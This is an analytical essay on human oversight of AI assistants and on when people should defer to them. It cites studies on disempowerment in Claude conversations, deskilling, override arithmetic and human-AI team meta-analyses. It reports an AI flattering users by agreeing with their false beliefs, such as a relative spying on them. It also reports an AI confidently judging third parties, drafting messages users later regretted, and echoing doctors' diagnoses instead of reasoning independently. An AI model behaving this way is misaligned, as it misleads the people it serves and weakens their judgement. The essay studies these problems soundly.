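An analyst can rerun the numbers with the other method, but someone who asks whether to leave their partner can't try both choices, and much of the answer depends on what they value. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone may be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that an area with endangered species is degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above conservation when they otherwise wouldn't. Or they might know what they think but,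 short of time, submit a public comment the assistant drafted that misstates their position.

Researchers reading a conversation usually can't tell what the user values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for these distortions. A Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives some of the rates as fractions.

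| What the AI might distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

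The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so it isn't a share of the severe cases. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs.

The averages also combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. A personal assistant that answers messages from friends and family would have more of its conversations on the riskier subjects.

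In the relationship conversations, Claude's drafts could determine what users said. One group of users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. The users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users could have rewritten any of these messages before sending them.

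Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, for example that a relative was spying on them. Inventing facts was a less common cause. Claude also made confident claims about things it couldn't know, especially other people's thoughts and feelings. An assistant that calls a user's friend "toxic" after an argument, for instance, has heard only the user's side.

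### What users' ratings reveal

In feedback that users chose to submit, they gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. This held for beliefs, value judgements and actions. People may enjoy being told that they are right or having a difficult message written for them. A company that trains its model on such ratings could therefore encourage the model to do these things, although Sharma and colleagues suggest that some people may really want to defer to an assistant.

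A thumbs-up records how someone felt at that moment. The user may regret the message a week later and never change the rating. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. This makes it hard to interpret another finding from the same feedback, that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, because the users who gave feedback may have changed during that year as much as the model did.

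The rates depend on how well Claude judged its own conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but with only four levels this is a lenient test, since it counts calling a moderate case severe as agreement. Because severe cases make up less than one conversation in a thousand, even a few such mistakes could inflate their rate. The rates could also be too low, because the initial screening missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations, and users who never expressed regret left no sign that anything had gone wrong.

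The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the people who sent Claude's romantic messages would have done better alone or would have copied a friend's wording instead.

### Losing the skill to judge advice

A person who relies on advice for long enough may become worse at judging it. *From More to Better* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, which are skills developers need to check what the AI has written.

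The same article raises a concern about junior data analysts, who used to develop judgement through routine tasks that AI can now do. A beginner can get a working database query from an assistant without understanding how the data fit together, and so may not suspect when the result is misleading. The article proposes that people review AI-generated analyses together, so that juniors can see how experienced colleagues question the results.

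Experienced people who use AI may lose skills, just as beginners may fail to learn them. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of doctors at several Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of these patients after they had begun using AI in other examinations.

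The result is consistent with doctors having come to depend on the AI to direct their attention. But the study was observational, and other changes could have contributed to the decline. The patients examined without AI may have been different in the later period, or the doctors may have been busier. A short comparison also can't show whether the decline would continue or whether some practice without AI would reverse it. A randomised trial with a control group that never used the AI would be more convincing.

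Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when someone who has satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars. They would count losing a skill the person needs to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. A traveller can safely forget how to read a printed timetable, but forgetting how to tell whether a fare is reasonable is riskier, because the traveller then has to rely on the assistant that proposes the fare.

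### Making people think first

If people tend to adopt the first opinion they hear, one remedy is to have them decide before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other designs that interrupt quick agreement, such as making people wait for the advice or request it. These designs reduced agreement with wrong advice more than adding an explanation did. People still agreed with some wrong advice, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from the designs than those who don't.

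A company that judges its assistant by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the designs that work best. Users can do something similar themselves. KIberblick suggests writing down which way one leans before asking the AI. This offers limited protection. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts who had already taken a position gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, though they at least knew there was a disagreement.

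Asking people for a reason is probably a stronger check if they have to write it before hearing the agent's, because they then have nothing to copy. Anthropic's analysts gave their reasons after they had finished, and most of them repeated something the agent had said. Rewarding correct answers seems to help little. In the experiments by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely reduced the effect of the false suggestions.

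An AI can help people make better decisions by expressing uncertainty in plain language. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool introduced its answers with first-person phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Hedging is only useful if the AI does it when its answers are more likely to be wrong. Users learn nothing from it if every answer is hedged, and they get no warning when the AI is confidently wrong.

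An assistant could also present several options. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each one, or ask for the user's view first, but they haven't tested either idea. Turner thinks a carefully written instruction file could already make an agent point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This would take longer, and the agent would still decide which options to include. For example, it might give a traveller good arguments for two insurance policies without mentioning that their bank card already covers the trip.

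### The price of more caution

A remedy that makes people reject more bad advice may also make them reject more good advice. In Hossain and colleagues' test of approval screens, replacing a short description with a summary of consequences cut approval of unsafe requests by about 31 percentage points, but also cut approval of safe ones by almost 6.

Half the requests in that experiment were unsafe, which made caution worthwhile. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, the summary would stop about three more unsafe requests but block about 58 more safe ones. That is a good tradeoff if an unsafe request could empty a bank account and a blocked one only has to be repeated, but a poor one if the requests are about wording birthday messages. Users would benefit more from these remedies if an assistant used them only for decisions where a mistake is serious or the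 answer depends on the user's own values.

A review that only looks for errors would miss much of the influence in Anthropic's trial because, as KIberblick points out, there was nothing wrong with the analysts' choices. A reviewer would have to ask which alternatives the analysts had considered and whether a different choice would change the result. An agent can quickly answer the second question by repeating the analysis with the other options.

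### When following advice is sensible

People often benefit from following the advice of doctors, guidebooks and well-informed friends. The analysts in Anthropic's trial may have benefited from the agent too. Of the 50 who used it, 3 made serious errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The comparison is weak because the analysts chose whether to use the agent, and those who worked without it had less experience on average. But an analyst who knows the agent makes fewer coding mistakes has a good reason to let it write the code.

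Resisting AI advice doesn't always show good judgement. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. The doctors didn't know when to trust the tool over their own judgement. They often replaced its confident predictions with their own, and on average they did no better with it than without it.

People may also delegate a decision because they would rather spend their time on something else. Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values, rather than treating it as harmful in itself. By that standard, a traveller who says "choose any policy that covers cancellation" has kept the part of the decision they care about and can reasonably ignore the rest.

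The analysts had not delegated in this way. The cooperative had asked for their judgement, and more than half of them thought the recommendation was mainly their own. An organisation that treats an expert's signature as evidence of an independent opinion would have been wrong about most of the choices behind the recommendation. Telling the cooperative that the agent had chosen the measure of productivity would not have changed the estimate, but the board could then have asked for the other measure.

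## Whether a person in charge improves the result

Nobody could mark the Greenfields analysts right or wrong, because every option they chose between was defensible. When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure whether letting a person override the AI, by replacing its answer with their own, produces more right answers or fewer. An override helps if it corrects an error and does harm if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

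### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A person reviews every answer, corrects 30% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the right ones. This adds 30 right answers and removes 45, leaving 885. The AI would have done better alone, even though the person is six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

Write a for the AI's accuracy, r for the share of its errors that the person corrects, and q for the share of its right answers that the person overturns. The pair's accuracy is

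a(1 − q) + (1 − a)r

This is higher than a only when (1 − a)r > aq, which rearranges to

r/q > a/(1 − a)

At 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1, so the share of errors corrected must be more than nine times the share of right answers overturned. The same person can be a great help to a weak AI and a hindrance to a strong one:

| AI's accuracy alone | Break-even ratio r/q | Pair's accuracy if r = 30% and q = 5% | Highest q that does no harm if r = 30% |
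|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% | 3.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.35% | 0.3% |

If the AI is right 99% of the time, even someone who corrects every error makes the result worse if they overturn more than about 1% of the right answers. In practice, the share of errors they correct and the share of right answers they overturn would change as the AI improved, because people might overrule it less often and its remaining errors would probably be harder to spot.

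The break-even point also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an uncorrected error does harm L and a spoiled right answer does harm M, the ratio has to exceed a/(1 − a) multiplied by M/L. Suppose an assistant pays invoices, and paying a fraudulent one is ten times as bad as delaying a genuine one. At 90% accuracy, the break-even ratio falls from 9 to 0.9. The reviewer who corrected 30 errors and spoiled 45 right answers reduces total harm from 1,000 units to 745, despite lowering accuracy.

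A person can also review only some of the answers. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time on a difficult fifth of the questions and 97.5% of the time on the rest, or 90% overall. If the same reviewer sees only the difficult fifth, the pair's accuracy rises to 91.8%. This requires the AI to identify the difficult questions, and an overconfident AI would send the reviewer the wrong ones.

### Forty-six doctors and a fallible adviser

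In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report an experiment detailed enough to fill in these rates. Forty-six physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's choice with passages from its sources, rated whether each passage supported that choice, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

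The published counts imply that the AI by itself was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so that result no longer looks like a success for the partnership.

| | AI right (644 cases) | AI wrong (92 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |
| Final answer right | 577 | 31 |

The physicians corrected 34% of the AI's errors and gave a wrong final answer in 10% of the cases where the AI was right. The first rate is a little over three times the second, but at this level of AI accuracy it had to be seven times the second for the physicians to match the AI alone. In 61 of the 67 cases where the AI was right and the final answer was wrong, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's, so too little trust in the AI did more damage here than too much.

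The physicians knew things the AI didn't. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have got 692 answers right, or 94%. But it was hard to know which to believe, and the sources were a poor guide. Among physicians who began with the right answer when the AI was wrong, 23 of 25 kept it if they thought no source supported the AI, compared with 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

Those last groups are small, and they were based on the physicians' own ratings. The experiment also used exam questions rather than patients, and newer systems have long surpassed the open-weight model it tested, Llama-4 Scout. Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time.

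### What a hundred earlier experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how common this pattern was. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

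Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. Pairs of a person and an AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, a medium to large difference. They scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.07 lower. People usually did better with the AI's help, but on the measures studied, either they or the AI would have done better still alone.

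In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the evidence almost entirely concerns AI-in-the-loop arrangements. Readers can infer little from it about agents that act and then seek approval.

The type of task made a difference. The pair scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI working alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The creative gain could be due to chance because it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI doing the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then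 chose between their answers.

Who was better alone mattered more. If the people were better, the pair beat both by 0.46. If the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one experiment show the contrast, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
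| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel result fits this. A review is either real or fake, so guessing gets 50%, and people alone barely beat that. If people had overturned about 9% of the AI's answers at random, the person and AI together would have scored the same 69%. In the bird task, people had to correct at least 63% of the AI's errors for the pair to reach 90%, which they couldn't have done by chance.

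### The same comparison with generative AI

Those experiments all predate today's models, and most used systems that classified images or predicted outcomes. There was some reason to think the loss would disappear. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

It did not disappear when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October for generative AI only, using an almost entirely different set of studies.

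| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Pair compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |
| Experiments behind the second comparison | 106 | 54 |

Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, though this is a correlation across studies that also differed in other ways. Working alone, the AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, and the two did about equally well on creative tasks.

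The 2026 figures may contain errors because AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers, judging whether they qualified and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second AI from a different company agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked, but two models can miss the same errors. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the models studied are probably at least a year older than those people use now.

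Both analyses also slightly underestimate the pair, because they compare it with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher in an experiment, and that higher score is sometimes due to luck. This matters most when people and AI perform about equally well. It can't explain a result such as the fake hotel reviews, where their scores were 18 points apart.

Many people use these tools for office work, where the missing comparison with AI alone is a serious problem. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included a result for AI alone. The rest can show that someone writes a better report with a chatbot than without one, but not whether the person improved the chatbot's first draft.

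### Diagnosis with three arms

Medicine has some of the clearest trials because researchers can score a doctor, an AI, and a doctor using an AI on the same cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through case descriptions, and half of the physicians had access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a later trial on managing patients' care found that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took more time, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

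One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use a chatbot. For *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore built one that guided the collaboration. It made its own assessment, compared it with the doctor's, and summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Of the seventy physicians who took part, some saw the AI's opinion first, and the others gave their own first, using ordinary references.

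| Who answered | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% | – |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The guided tool helped much more than plain access had in 2024. The pairs still did not beat the AI, but the remaining gap could be due to chance because the AI's score comes from only 30 responses. The paper's abstract gives that score as 90% rather than 87%.

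When physicians gave their diagnoses first, the AI often failed to provide an independent second opinion, even though it had been instructed to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI repeated all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. A doctor may mistake such a copied answer for independent confirmation.

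This complicates the advice to make up one's mind before asking. Forming an opinion first can help people reject bad advice, but it can also influence the AI and lead people to reject good advice. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored almost 9 points higher than those who answered first. When Chanda and colleagues' physicians missed a right answer, they had usually rejected it in favour of their own.

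Members of the public do worse than doctors. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios to assess, and concluded that people are better off with an online search or their own judgement than with a chatbot. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, so gaps in their knowledge are unlikely to be the main cause. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that users often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the model sometimes misled them. Unlike exam questions, which list the relevant symptoms, these conversations depend on users knowing which symptoms to mention.

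### Three ways of forecasting with AI

Forecasts are useful for this comparison because they can be checked against what happened. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a study in which 77 people in Berkeley, some with an AI model and some without, estimated the probability of events that people were betting on in the prediction market Polymarket. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering "50%" every time scores 25. Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

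| Forecasters | Number | Average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone | 4 models | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who worked through the question with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

Overall, the people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, barely better than people alone and far worse than the models. But the nine who reasoned alongside the AI did better than any of the four models. These nine scored higher than the others on intellectual humility, curiosity and taking other people's perspective. General cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people working alone, but not among those with AI.

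Ming calls this a pilot, and two of its groups have only nine people each. Sorting people after the fact also can't show that a style of working caused the result. The people classed as copying their model's answers had an average error of 10.4, which is puzzling because even the weakest of the four models had an error of 7.1. Perhaps they adjusted the numbers or drew harder questions. The group that did worst is the most worrying. Its nine members checked their own guesses against the AI, which many people would regard as responsible use, but they would have done better by answering "50%" to everything.

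### Guiding an agent through everyday tasks

Doctors and forecasters choose an answer, but people use a personal assistant to get a job done. *CowPilot* (2025) tested website tasks with an agent that people could pause, correct and hand control back to. The agent alone completed 48% of the tasks, people alone 89%, and the two together 95%. With the agent's help, people took an average of 1.1 steps themselves, compared with almost ten when they worked alone.

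This is the section's most encouraging result for having a person in charge, and the override calculation explains much of it. At 48% accuracy the break-even ratio is 0.92, so almost any correction helps. People were also far better than the agent at these tasks, which is when pairs gained in the 2024 meta-analysis. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and today's models are far better. With an agent that completes 95% of such tasks alone, the break-even ratio would be 19.

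The reduction in steps did not clearly save time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that on standard tasks the same tool's agent took an average of 93 seconds and the person's interventions another 24. Users gave a neutral rating when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone. Although the interventions were short, someone who has to watch the agent for the other 93 seconds in case it goes wrong gains little free time.

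*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested agents as daily assistants and examined user involvement in planning and execution separately. Involving users in planning sometimes made the plan worse. Involving them in execution made no consistent difference, except in one task, where the agent had selected the wrong itinerary and users helped because they could recognise the mistake and correct it.

The agent also has to be able to use the help. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), which varies how much a person takes part, Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal on 86.7% of research tasks but used very little of its human collaborator's input, and none of the proposals passed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, used human input much more in coding tasks but improved no more, because it couldn't do the work even when told what was needed.

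None of these experiments used an assistant like those on sale in late 2026, with months of access to one person's mail and calendar. They also measured whether the agent completed a set task, but not the harm it might do along the way. A direct test would give the same assistant and errands to people who approve each step, people who only watch and people who do neither, then compare completed errands, harmful mistakes and time spent.

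### The case for keeping a person in charge

The best argument for a person in charge of a personal assistant is that the person's own wishes often determine the right answer. An AI can be 90% accurate about skin conditions whatever the patient prefers, but the right hotel depends partly on what the traveller wants. If the traveller rejects the assistant's choice because they want to be near the sea, the override is correct by definition and can't spoil a right answer. An override can still spoil a right answer about facts, such as whether the hotel is near the sea.

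There is good evidence that agents need this knowledge. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, the best agent's success on database tasks fell by more than half when it had to ask for details instead of already having them. But the person has to pass the knowledge on, and the public's conversations about symptoms show how much can get lost. A final yes or no conveys little of it, because a traveller who only approves or rejects hotels may never mention the sea.

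A second argument is that people can handle unusual cases, unlike those the AI learned from. Vaccaro and colleagues would consider keeping a person involved where errors are rare but disastrous, even if the average result got worse. The argument is plausible but has limited support. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested people and AI together on such unfamiliar cases in three difficult tasks, and the pairs did no better than the AI alone. A person may notice that something is odd without knowing what to do about it. With an everyday assistant, noticing may be enough, because the user can, for example, stop a payment and phone the bank.

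The third argument is statistical. Someone less accurate than the AI can still improve the result. Suppose the AI's forecasts have an average squared error of 1 and the person's have 2. If neither leans consistently too high or too low and their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts has an error of (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75, which is better than either. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of about 1.10, so the AI does better alone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that in practice a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the group's can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already has. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system's forecasts combined with the market's consensus were more accurate than the consensus alone.

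In that case a formula combined the opinions, whereas the person in charge of an assistant both holds one of the opinions and decides between them. The person's errors and the AI's are also often related. Chanda and colleagues' physicians were wrong at first on 27% of the questions that the AI got right and on 48% of those it got wrong, because the latter were harder. Once either the person or the AI has read the other's answer, their opinions are even less independent.

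### The case against

Keeping a person in charge takes some of that person's time, though how much depends on the task. The physicians in the trial on managing patients' care were slower with GPT-4. Those in the 2024 diagnosis trial were slightly faster with a model, at 519 seconds per case instead of 565, but that difference could be due to chance. Users buy a personal assistant to avoid spending time on a task, so the time they spend directing it should be compared with spending none.

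People are also inconsistent. The forecasters in Ming's pilot had similar tools, but their results ranged from better than the models to worse than a coin flip. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell over a session, which suggests that even the same person's performance varies. A company therefore can't assume that the same approval button protects every user equally.

The most serious objection is that a person in charge can make a bad system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examines rules that let public agencies use algorithms for important decisions if an official oversees them. He accepts that this might be a good compromise if officials could reliably catch an algorithm's errors and unfairness. He argues that they can't, so the rules make everyone less careful without reducing the risk. The rules let an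 agency adopt a flawed algorithm it might otherwise have had to reject, and then escape responsibility for the harm.

The trials only partly support Green's premise. People corrected some errors but missed many, and in several trials people with AI did much better than people alone. Finding that people with AI did worse than AI alone doesn't prove his point either, because his alternative to a badly overseen algorithm may be no algorithm at all. But the trials do undermine the assumption that adding a person must make a system safer, which is almost all his argument requires.

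Green writes about governments deciding other people's bail or benefits. Someone who lets an assistant book their holiday, by contrast, chose the assistant, knows what they wanted and can stop using it, but the false reassurance can still arise. A company that wants its assistant to have access to a user's bank account can point out that the user approves every payment, and the user may grant access for that reason. If they then approve payments without reading them, a low spending limit would have protected the account better.
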